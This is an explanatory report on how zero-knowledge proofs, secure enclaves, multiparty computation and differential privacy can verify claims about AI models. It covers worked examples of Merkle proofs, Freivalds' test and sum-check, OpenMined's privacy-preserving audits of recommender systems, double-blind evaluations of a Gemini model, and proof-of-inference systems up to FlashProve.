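# Zero-knowledge proofs, secure computation and structured transparency in AI governance

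## What can these cryptographic tools do, and why does AI governance want them?

Zero-knowledge proofs, multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves are techniques for using or checking information without seeing all of it. Blockchain developers were among the first to adopt several of them widely. Researchers in AI governance, the field concerned with rules for AI systems and how to enforce them, now want to use these techniques to check the claims AI developers make about their models.

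An AI developer may state how much computing power a training run used, which data it excluded, or which model answers its users. To check these claims, an outsider would need access to the model, the training data or the records of users' conversations. The developer has commercial, legal and security reasons to withhold all of these, so outsiders usually take its word.

### What developers keep secret

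A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, software starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. The amount of calculation this takes is the model's training compute.

During inference, a computer combines a user's prompt with the finished model's weights to calculate an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it, which is the main reason many developers guard them closely.

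*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the team had changed both the indicators and the set of companies. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) but not in 2025. The index measures only disclosure, and a published figure is the company's own account of what it did.

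Customers face a smaller version of the problem every day. A provider can advertise one model and quietly run a cheaper one, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. The customer sees the text and perhaps a few statistics about it, but has no access to the weights or the machines. Customers can't run the advertised model themselves to compare answers if its weights are secret, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that doing so is infeasible for large models.

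In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues find that having an independent auditor inspect a model in confidence and certify it is a weaker arrangement than financial auditing. Investors read the same balance sheet that the accountant certified, whereas users of an AI model receive answers, and nothing ties a given answer to the certified model. The auditor could keep a copy of the model and rerun queries on request, but users would then depend on an auditor whom the inspected company pays, and the auditor would have to start again whenever the model changed. Some companies may not want to show their models even to auditors.

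Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model on them, and because some tests for dangerous capabilities contain sensitive or classified material. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting hosted by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes work on running audits without the developer handing over its model or the auditor handing over its questions. Such audits are an example of structured transparency, which aims to let information serve an agreed use while preventing other uses.

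AI governance could involve checking many claims besides a model's identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several that FlexHEG, a proposed hardware design, would cover, including claims about the quantity of compute, the training data, the training techniques and the conditions of deployment. It also lists claims that a developer did *not* perform certain operations, which are harder to check because the developer has to account for everything its chips did.

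### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Most schemes for checking such claims begin with a hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or several terabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files that share one. That can change as attacks improve. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had demonstrated a practical way to produce two messages with the same SHA-1 hash.

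A hash can serve as a commitment, a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its weights in January. If a court or regulator obtains the weights in June, it can hash them and compare the two values. The developer cannot substitute another model unnoticed, because the hashes would differ.

Using a hash to hide data takes a little more care than using it to show that the data hasn't changed. Nobody will guess a set of weights, but a training record may be a well-known novel, and anyone can hash the novel and look for a match. The usual remedy is to attach a secret random number to each record before hashing it, so that someone who guesses the record can't confirm the guess without the number.

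To check a single hash, the verifier needs the entire file. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, lets a regulator examine one training record without receiving the whole dataset.

Take eight records, r1 to r8. The developer hashes each one, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes the results in pairs: h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. Two further rounds of pairing leave one hash at the top, the root, and the developer publishes only that. Now suppose the regulator asks for record 3. The developer sends r3 and three other hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. With H as the hash function, the regulator calculates:

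- h3 = H(r3)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the last value equals the published root, r3 is the record the developer committed to. The three hashes the developer sent are the siblings of the nodes on the path from the record to the root, one for each level. Doubling the number of records adds one level, and so one hash. For a tree over 2³⁰ records (about a billion), the developer would send 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

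*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, calls such a sequence of hashes an inclusion proof. The technique is mature, and Google Chrome has used it to confirm that certain website certificates, the files that establish a site's identity, appear in a public log.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. To show that it left a record out, a developer can sort the leaves by hash value and reveal the two neighbouring leaves that the record would fall between. The verifier also needs assurance that the whole tree is sorted, because otherwise the record could be elsewhere in it.

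A second weakness is that a developer could give the regulator one commitment and its customers another. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* discusses the same problem for public logs, where an operator can show different roots to different people. Publishing the root in one place, where everyone reads the same value, prevents this.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a model or a dataset but does not guarantee how the developer then uses it, so a company can commit to one model and serve another. A zero-knowledge proof can link the secret to its use. It lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the secret.

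An example with two balls shows how this is possible. Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is red-green colour-blind and doubts that the balls differ. He hides both behind his back, shows one, hides it again, and then shows one of the two at random. Anna has to say whether he switched. They repeat this 20 times.

Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, give the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof, and the game has all of them:

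- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a true claim convinces an honest verifier. If the colours differ, Anna answers correctly every time.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover with a false claim fails, except with a very small probability. If the balls are the same colour, Anna can only guess. She is right half the time, and her chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.
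- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Ben knew the right answer to each question before he asked it, so Anna's answers do not tell him which ball is red.

Cryptographers define the third property precisely with a simulator, a procedure that produces a transcript that looks like a real exchange without having the secret. Ben could write such a transcript himself without knowing the secret, so the transcript cannot reveal it.

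A recording of Anna and Ben's game would persuade nobody else, because they could have agreed on the questions beforehand. But regulators need evidence that other people can check later. Many modern systems therefore take the verifier's random questions from a hash of the prover's own earlier messages, so that the prover cannot choose convenient ones. The result is a single message that anyone can check. If it is also short and quick to verify, it is a zkSNARK, the type of proof that most work on AI uses.

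Applied to a model, the claim takes roughly this form:

*I know weights w such that commit(w) = c and model(w, x) = y.*

In this proof, called a proof of inference, the verifier knows the commitment c, the prompt x and the answer y, but only the prover knows the weights w. A proof of training instead shows that a stated training procedure, run on committed data, produced the committed weights. Garg and colleagues want to combine the two, so that a chain of proofs links the data to the model and the model to each answer.

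### Other ways to compute on secrets

A zero-knowledge proof needs a prover who holds the whole secret, but often no single party does. For example, a hospital has patient records, a company has a model, and neither will show the other what it has. Multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Hospitals could use it to train a model on their combined records, or a user could query a model without revealing the question to the model's owner or receiving the weights.

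Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. The owner of the data encrypts it and sends it to someone else's computer, which performs the calculation and returns an encrypted result that only the owner can decrypt. Early schemes supported either addition or multiplication. Jandali and colleagues note that Craig Gentry devised the first scheme that supported both. Together, these two operations are enough to build any calculation.

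A secure enclave is a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner. A cloud company, for example, can run a program in an enclave without being able to read the program's memory. The chip also signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running inside, and a remote user can check the signature before sending any data.

The other tools can hide the inputs to a computation, but they do not stop the result from exposing them. Someone who learns the average salary of 50 employees, and then the average of the 49 who remain after one leaves, can work out the salary of the person who left, provided the others' pay has not changed. Differential privacy addresses this by adding enough random noise to published results that any result is almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data.

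The table sets the tools side by side in their basic forms.

| Tool | What stays secret | From whom | What it proves | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The weights or data behind the published value | Everyone but the owner | That the owner has not swapped them since | The hash function |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The prover's weights or data | The verifier | That the stated computation on the secret gave the stated result | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
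| Multiparty computation | Each party's input | The other parties | Nothing that an outsider can check later | That too many parties do not collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data owner's input and result | The operator of the computer | Nothing | The cryptography, and the operator to run the right calculation |
| Secure enclave | Code and data inside the enclave | The machine's owner | Which software is running | The chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine |
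| Differential privacy | Whether one person's record is in the data | Readers of the result | Nothing | Whoever holds the raw data and adds the noise |

### Privacy and integrity

The column on proof has several blanks because the tools serve two different ends, privacy and integrity. Privacy means that nobody learns the secret, and integrity means that the computation was the one claimed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) expresses integrity as the equation Output = Program(Input), meaning that the answer came from this program and this input.

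Homomorphic encryption in its basic form keeps data private but doesn't prove that the computation was done correctly. The operator cannot read the encrypted prompt, but it can run a smaller model on it than the customer paid for, and the decrypted answer would look normal. Participants in a multiparty computation may be satisfied with the result, but as Allen and colleagues point out, the protocol leaves no proof for an outsider to verify afterwards. A regulator who took no part in the computation would therefore have no proof to check.

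Integrity without privacy is also common. If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can rerun a query and compare the answers. Some products with "zk" in their name also provide integrity without privacy. Allen and colleagues give the example of zkRollups, which compress the checking of many blockchain transactions into one short proof. The transactions are public, so the proof doesn't need to hide them. Such a proof would not be enough for a developer with secret weights, since it might leak information about them.

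Privacy sometimes depends on integrity. If a patient sends a medical question over an encrypted connection to a program that forwards every question to an insurer, the insurer learns the question even though the encryption works. The patient needs to know which program is at the other end of the connection, and attestation by a secure enclave is meant to show this.

Of the tools in the table, only zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves offer both properties at once. Generating a zero-knowledge proof has taken far more computing than the inference it covers, but users need to trust little besides the mathematics. Enclaves need much less computing, but their users have to trust a chip manufacturer and whoever guards the building. Computing requirements and the need for trust are therefore the two limits on what these tools can do for AI governance. Much of the interest in them goes back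 to the cypherpunks, a movement that hoped to protect people with cheap encryption instead of relying on trusted authorities.

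## What is structured transparency, and how has it been used to audit AI systems?

Structured transparency is meant to let an auditor learn what they need from information that encryption would keep from outsiders, while preventing any other use of it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework under that name, with examples from open research, energy management and credit scoring. Its first author, Andrew Trask, also founded OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software has since put the framework into practice at several companies.

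### Why sharing information is hard

The framework starts from the copy problem. Someone who receives a file can keep it, pass it on or use it for another purpose, and the sender has only contracts and lawsuits to prevent this. For example, a hospital that sends patient records to a university for a cancer study has no technical way to stop a copy from reaching an insurer.

Information often comes in bundles, which makes this problem worse because sharing one fact means sharing many. A customer who shows a driving licence in a bar wants to prove only that she is old enough to drink, but the barman also sees her name and address. She can't show him her date of birth alone, because he needs the photograph and the rest of the card to believe it.

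*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) also describes an edit problem, in which the recipient can't tell whether the sender altered the information before sending it. A recipient who fears edits will tend to ask for complete originals, which means more information gets copied.

A common remedy is a trusted third party that examines all the information and reports only what matters. But the third party could misuse that information, so someone has to oversee the third party, and someone else has to oversee the overseer. This is called the recursive oversight problem, or the recursive enforcement problem.

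Trask and his co-authors called these barriers "less fundamental than they often appear" in their 2020 abstract. In a later revision, they stated that the copy problem is not solvable and claimed progress only on the problems that amplify it. The revision is more careful, since no technique can recall a file from someone who already has it. But the tools can often make the copy unnecessary by letting a researcher send a question to the data and get back only the answer. The researcher can still copy the answer, so both sides have to agree on how much it may reveal.

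### The five components in one audit

The framework divides the task into five components: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance. A hypothetical audit illustrates each one.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform's recommender system amplifies extremist content, but the company will not share its viewing logs or its model. The researcher decides to compare extremist videos' share of recommendations with their share of views that users reach through search. If those shares are 5 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, the ratio is 2.5, which would suggest amplification. The researcher needs only this ratio from the logs.

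Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. In the simplest arrangement, the researcher sends code to the company's server, and the logs stay there. This protects the company's data from the researcher but doesn't protect the researcher's data from the company. If the list of extremist videos came from the police and had to stay secret, the two sides would need multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption or a secure enclave. Bluemke and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multiparty computation needs less computation but many more messages between the parties.

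Output privacy means that the recipient can't infer the inputs from the result. A single ratio over millions of views reveals almost nothing about any one viewer, but a table of views by town, age and hour might identify someone who lives in a small town. Differential privacy is the main tool for protecting output privacy.

Input verification lets the recipient check that the information came from the right source. The company could remove embarrassing rows from its logs before the researcher's code runs. To guard against this, it could publish the root of a Merkle tree over each day's log before anyone asked about that day. Volunteers who had saved their own recommendations could then request inclusion proofs to check that their entries were in the tree. The root alone would only let people check that the log hadn't changed since the root was published. Catching an entry that was false from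 the start would require a record that contradicts it.

Output verification lets the recipient check the computation. Without it, the company could run the code, get a ratio of 2.5 and report 1.0. A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation from a secure enclave could show that the approved code, run on the committed logs, gave the reported ratio.

Flow governance determines who may approve or change the arrangement. Bluemke and colleagues compare it to a safe-deposit box that needs several keys. The company, the researcher's university and a users' association could each hold one share of a decryption key, and multiparty computation can enforce a rule that any two of them can approve a query. The other two could then approve a query that the company opposes, so the company would have to accept that risk when it encrypted the logs.

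An audit does not always need all five. A company that studies its own data for its own use has no reason to deceive itself, so it can skip both kinds of verification. In an audit, the party that supplies the data usually has an interest in the result, so verification is hard to do without.

### From personal data to AI models

The 2020 framework was mostly about protecting personal data. Bluemke and colleagues applied it to AI governance by treating the model as the secret. Publishing the weights lets anyone examine a model, but the developer can't take them back if the model turns out to have dangerous uses, which is the copy problem again. Giving access through an interface that returns only the model's answers avoids this, and the developer can withdraw that access later. Researchers who need more can request specific parts, such as earlier test results or the training code, instead of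 everything.

A version of the edit problem also arises in AI auditing. A school that buys a tutoring app may learn that auditors approved its model, but the developer may have changed the model since. Bluemke and colleagues propose a public registry of models and audits, with cryptographic evidence that a deployed model is the one in the registry. They also consider a therapy app whose developer must check the quality of the model's replies without reading what patients write.

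They argue that these systems should use open standards and work together, as the internet's protocols do. An audit is of little use to the school if the auditor's software and the app's can't refer to the same version of a model. They also worry that a single company could own the infrastructure that audits depend on.

OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, submitted to a US government agency, argues for this kind of audit on the grounds that auditors want "answers, not data". That is true of auditors with a precise question, but investigators who don't yet know what is wrong often find out by browsing through records, which is difficult in a system that releases only approved answers.

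### What OpenMined's audits asked and found

OpenMined's main product is PySyft, an open-source library for the programming language Python. An audit with PySyft usually goes like this:

1. The owner loads the real data onto a secure server and gives the researcher a mock version, which has the same structure but invented contents.
2. The researcher writes and tests code on the mock data, then submits the code with an explanation of the question.
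3. The owner reads the submission and approves or refuses it.
4. If the owner approves, the server runs the code on the real data and releases only the result.

Twitter was an early partner. The OpenMined response mentions a joint study of political bias in Twitter's recommendation algorithms, but doesn't give its findings or duration. The response shows that a large platform was willing to take part, but not that the method produced an answer.

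The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In 2022 it launched a project to let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the audit of Dailymotion, a French video platform, in the project's first phase in 2023. The company uploaded data that linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. The researchers submitted code to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved it, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

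OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds results from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Researchers there studied how the algorithm distributes job postings across industries. They also found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. Both audits used PySyft for remote analysis and OpenDP, a differential privacy library, to protect individual users. Neither account includes how long the audits took, but Beers and Toner report that the audits avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data.

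Of the five components, these audits had input privacy, output privacy and a simple form of flow governance, with the company making the decisions. Verification was weaker. Beers and Toner list protection against an owner who deletes records, or swaps the audited model for another, as something future versions could include. The finding about suggestive videos therefore depends on Dailymotion having supplied complete and accurate data. Nothing suggests it didn't, but the software gave the researchers no way to check. A terrorist attack prompted the project, but none of the analyses that OpenMined lists dealt with terrorist content.

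The next trial, in 2024, used a language model. OpenMined worked with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tested whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it without revealing the model to one or the questions to the other. They used public stand-ins for both secrets: GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. PySyft ran inside a secure enclave, and both organisations had to approve the code.

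Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, or about 4%. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. Neither figure is a good guide to how long a real audit would take, because lawyers and security staff would have secrets to protect and much more code to read. The trial also left some information exposed, since Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code and the institute could see the model's architecture, meaning the way its calculations fit together.

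Real secrets came two years later. On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside organisations had tested a proprietary Google model without showing Google their questions or seeing the model's weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe two tests:

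- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. The prompts tried to elicit harmful answers on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

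The paper reports that the procedure worked with assets their owners wanted to protect, but it gives no duration and no score from either test.

OpenMined had to change the approval step to make this possible. In the earlier audits, the owner could read all the researcher's code. Google did not want to reveal all the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores answers. The new version lets each side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

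This worked only in part. Some of Google's code relied on proprietary functions that could not be put on the list, and replacing them would have been too much work for the project. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. A list of permitted functions also leaves one route for leaks, because the result has to leave the enclave and hidden code could in principle write part of a secret into it. A single score has little room for this, but a long table of statistics has more.

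Few people without a stake in these projects have assessed them. *Double Blind Evals* was written by people from Google, OpenMined and the organisations that took part in the tests. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined lists among PySyft's early funders and supporters in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The closest to an outside assessment is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 report that AVERI wrote before its own test of Gemini. It found that such methods would have to become significantly more efficient to be viable for the most capable ("frontier") models.

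*Double Blind Evals* instead names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and cites a computing overhead of less than 5% for the enclave. The two assessments can be reconciled because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need a cluster of many chips, and OpenMined and its partners have not yet shown the method on such a cluster. More evidence may come from NIST, the US standards agency, which is working with OpenMined to use PySyft in its own research on AI evaluation.

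### The owner can say no

In every deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could refuse any question. A company can therefore approve only the questions it expects to do well on. Readers of the published results can't tell which questions it refused, so a run of reassuring findings is weaker evidence than it appears. The 2024 trial kept a log of every action for its participants, and a public version of such a log could list refusals.

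Beers and Toner reply that the tools greatly weaken the reasons companies have long given for keeping researchers out, such as privacy, security and intellectual property, because researchers can get answers without seeing the data. Lawmakers can then require companies to cooperate. Their example is a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to provide internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

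This is a good reply, but compulsion would make the recommender audits' lack of input and output verification more serious. A company with something to hide can decline a voluntary audit, but if it is legally required to answer, it has a reason to tamper with the logs instead. A legal duty to answer would therefore need to come with both kinds of verification.

Owners also have legitimate reasons to read each question. They need to check that the code does what the researcher says and that the answer won't reveal more than they agreed to. Someone has to do these checks, but a court, a regulator or an independent panel could approve questions instead of the company, provided it had staff who could read the code.

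### How repeated answers leak data

An owner who checks each question separately can still miss what several answers reveal together, as with the two salary averages. A researcher with hundreds of answers can make many more such comparisons. Differential privacy uses a privacy budget to limit how much the answers reveal in total.

The limit rests on a number called epsilon (ε). Take two versions of a dataset that are identical except that one lacks a single person's record. A method satisfies differential privacy if, for every possible result,

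*P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)*

and the same holds with the two versions exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less a result says about any one person. At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11.

Suppose 4,213 users watched an extremist video, and a researcher asks for that number. One person can change the count by at most 1. The standard method for such a count adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the typical error (the standard deviation) is about 14. The server might return 4,201 or 4,226, and either is accurate enough for most purposes.

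But the server adds new noise to each answer, so a researcher could reduce the typical error to about 0.14 by asking the same question 10,000 times and averaging the answers. The researcher could then repeat this for all users except one, compare the two averages, and learn whether that person had watched the video.

The budget prevents this because the ε values of successive answers add up. If the owner sets a total of ε = 1, the server gives ten answers at 0.1 each and then stops. Averaging all ten still leaves a typical error of about 4.5 users, which is too large to expose any one of them. The ten answers together can change the odds that a given person is in the data by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), whatever questions the researcher chooses. All researchers have to share one budget, since otherwise they could pool their answers.

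This protection makes rare events harder to audit, and extremist content is often rare. If only 30 users had watched the video, a typical error of 14 would make the answer nearly useless. The researcher could use the whole budget on that one question and reduce the error to 1.4, but could then ask nothing else about the same data. OpenMined's summary of the Christchurch Call audits does not give the budget used, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the researchers gave up.

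A budget of this kind protects information about individual users but not facts about the company's business. For example, Dailymotion's top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, and noise that hides each user leaves that figure almost unchanged. Companies that want to keep such facts secret have to read the questions, which is another reason they are reluctant to give up the right to approve them.

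### Private but improper uses

An arrangement can satisfy all five components and still do harm. Suppose a government asks a video platform how many people in each district watched opposition speeches. Even if the logs stay encrypted, noise hides every individual, and a proof shows that the counts are right, the police still learn which districts to watch.

Bluemke and colleagues trace the framework to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that people care less about secrecy itself than about whether information flows in ways that suit its context. For example, patients expect a doctor to share their test results with a specialist but not with their employer. On this view, the flow of information to the police is improper even if the tools hide each viewer well, because people who watch a speech at home have not agreed to inform the government.

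Defenders of the framework accept the point. The 2020 paper discusses how people could misuse the tools, which enforce whatever flow the parties have agreed on. The framework's intended safeguard is flow governance. Bluemke and colleagues suggest giving a share of control to outside groups, such as those that protect the rights of vulnerable people, so that a query runs only if several parties approve it. In the example, a civil liberties group with a key could block the query. But someone has to decide who receives the keys, and a government that can demand the counts may also be able to choose the groups.

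## Can a provider prove which model produced an answer or a test score?

Dailymotion ran the researchers' code on its own server, so the researchers had to trust the company to report the true output. A proof of inference is meant to make such trust unnecessary when a provider runs a secret model.

For years, such proofs took far too much computing for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which produces them for a model with 400 billion weights. Proving an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating it.

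Developers have their own reasons to want these proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving a model's version is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because it would help a developer detect insider tampering.

### From a prompt to a proof

A proof of inference takes five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, usually once per model.
2. It runs the model on the user's prompt and keeps the intermediate results of every layer, or stage of the calculation.
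3. Software restates the run as a system of equations that hold only if every step was correct.
4. The provider produces a short proof that it knows weights and intermediate results that satisfy the equations, and that the weights match the commitment.
5. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

The user can read the answer before steps 3 and 4. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) calls this "predict, then prove". The proof can follow seconds or minutes later, which is soon enough for most audits.

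The equations use a finite field, a number system in which results wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 17, then 9 + 12 = 4. Real systems use primes of about ten digits or more. The arithmetic is exact, and every result stays below the prime. It also makes false claims easy to catch, because two different formulas of a simple kind give the same result for very few inputs.

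The proof also has to cover the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). A language model calculates a score for every possible next token. A provider can take the highest-scoring token every time, but many draw at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can give different answers. The equations must then include the rule for drawing and the random numbers, because otherwise the provider could pick any token it liked.

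### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. One matrix holds a layer's weights and the other represents the text. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result of such a multiplication with much less work than doing the multiplication.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The first entry, for example, is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Now suppose a provider claims that the last entry is 51 instead of 50. Once the provider has fixed its claim, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and calculates:

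- B × (3, 5) = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)
- A × (45, 61) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)
- claimed C × (3, 5) = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 51×5) = (167, 384)

The last two lines would be equal if the claim were true. Since 379 and 384 differ, the verifier knows the product is wrong.

The test would have missed this error only if the second random number had been 0. More generally, if a row has a wrong entry, then for any choice of the other random numbers, exactly one value of the number that multiplies the wrong entry makes that row pass. If the verifier draws from a field with p elements, the chance of missing a false claim is therefore at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion for a ten-digit prime.

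The test saves no work for matrices this small, since it takes 12 multiplications and computing the product directly takes 8. But for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test takes about 50 million.

### How sum-check hides the weights

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to read all three matrices, one of which holds the secret weights. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, also replaces a long calculation with a check at random points, but the verifier has much less to read.

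Take the same matrices and let the verifier pick the random numbers 2 and 3. The first tells both sides how to mix rows: (1 − 2) times the first row plus 2 times the second. This turns A into the single row (5, 6). The second number mixes columns in the same way, with −2 times the first column plus 3 times the second, and turns B into the single column (8, 10). Applying both mixtures to C leaves one number, 100. If C is the true product, then

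*5×8 + 6×10 = 100*

The prover now has to convince the verifier of this sum without showing the four numbers on the left. It draws a straight line through 5 and 6, which is 5 + z, and another through 8 and 10, which is 8 + 2z. It multiplies the two and sends the result:

*g(z) = 40 + 18z + 2z²*

At z = 0 this formula gives the first term of the sum (40), and at z = 1 it gives the second (60). The verifier checks that they add up to 100, then picks a random z, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The prover must show that the two lines pass through 9 and 16 at z = 4, since 9 × 16 = 144. If the sum were false, the prover would have to send a different formula to pass the first check. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so checking a random z would almost always reveal that the formula is wrong.

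Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so 12 rounds are enough for 4,096 terms. The verifier then needs only one value from each matrix. The prover can use a commitment designed for this purpose to show that the value from the weights is correct. The value from the other matrix is a claim about the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the next sum-check checks that claim. The proof works backwards in this way, starting at the answer and ending at the prompt, which the user already knows.

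In this plain form, g(z) would reveal a little about the weights. Zero-knowledge versions add random masks to hide it.

### Lookup tables and rounding

Between the matrix products, a model performs operations that addition and multiplication do not express well. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it calculates e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, then divides each by their total to get shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A finite field has no simple formula for powers of e.

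Proof systems therefore use lookup tables. Designers round the possible inputs to a limited set, say 65,536 values, and publish a table with the rounded result for each. The prover then shows that every pair of input and result in its run appears in the table, and can do this for millions of pairs at once. Designers can also split a large table into smaller ones. Because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, two tables with 256 rows each can replace one with 65,536.

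The weights are a problem too, because models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. The result can therefore depend on the order of the steps. In a common format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Writing an equation for every rounding adds a lot of work, so most systems first convert the weights to integers. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.37214 becomes 37. This conversion, called quantisation, slightly changes the model.

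### From GPT-2 to FlashProve

ZKML, a system from 2024, took about an hour to prove one run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the same year, zkLLM used graphics chips (GPUs) to produce proofs for models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proofs were smaller than 200 kilobytes. Even so, Qu, Sun and colleagues judged in *zkGPT* that existing systems either could not handle language models or had "tremendous overhead".

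FlashProve came out on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists authors from the company's Frontier Red Team, EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare, among others. They tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, and the prover's work depends on those 17 billion. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), this removes more than 95% of the calculation. Even after quantisation, the weights take up 232 GB, nearly three times the memory of the GPU that runs the prover, so FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's memory and sends them to the GPU in segments. One inference involves about 2,000 sum-checks.

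Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the main measurements, which Anthropic made on one H100, a GPU common in data centres:

- **Commitment:** about 39 minutes, once, for about 16 million requests.
- **Length:** at most 1,024 tokens per request.
- **Proving speed:** 111 tokens a second with 24 requests in a batch, and 17 tokens a second for a request on its own.
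- **Proof size:** 18.78 MB per request, plus a single download of about 6.5 MB for the commitment.
- **Checking time:** 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU.

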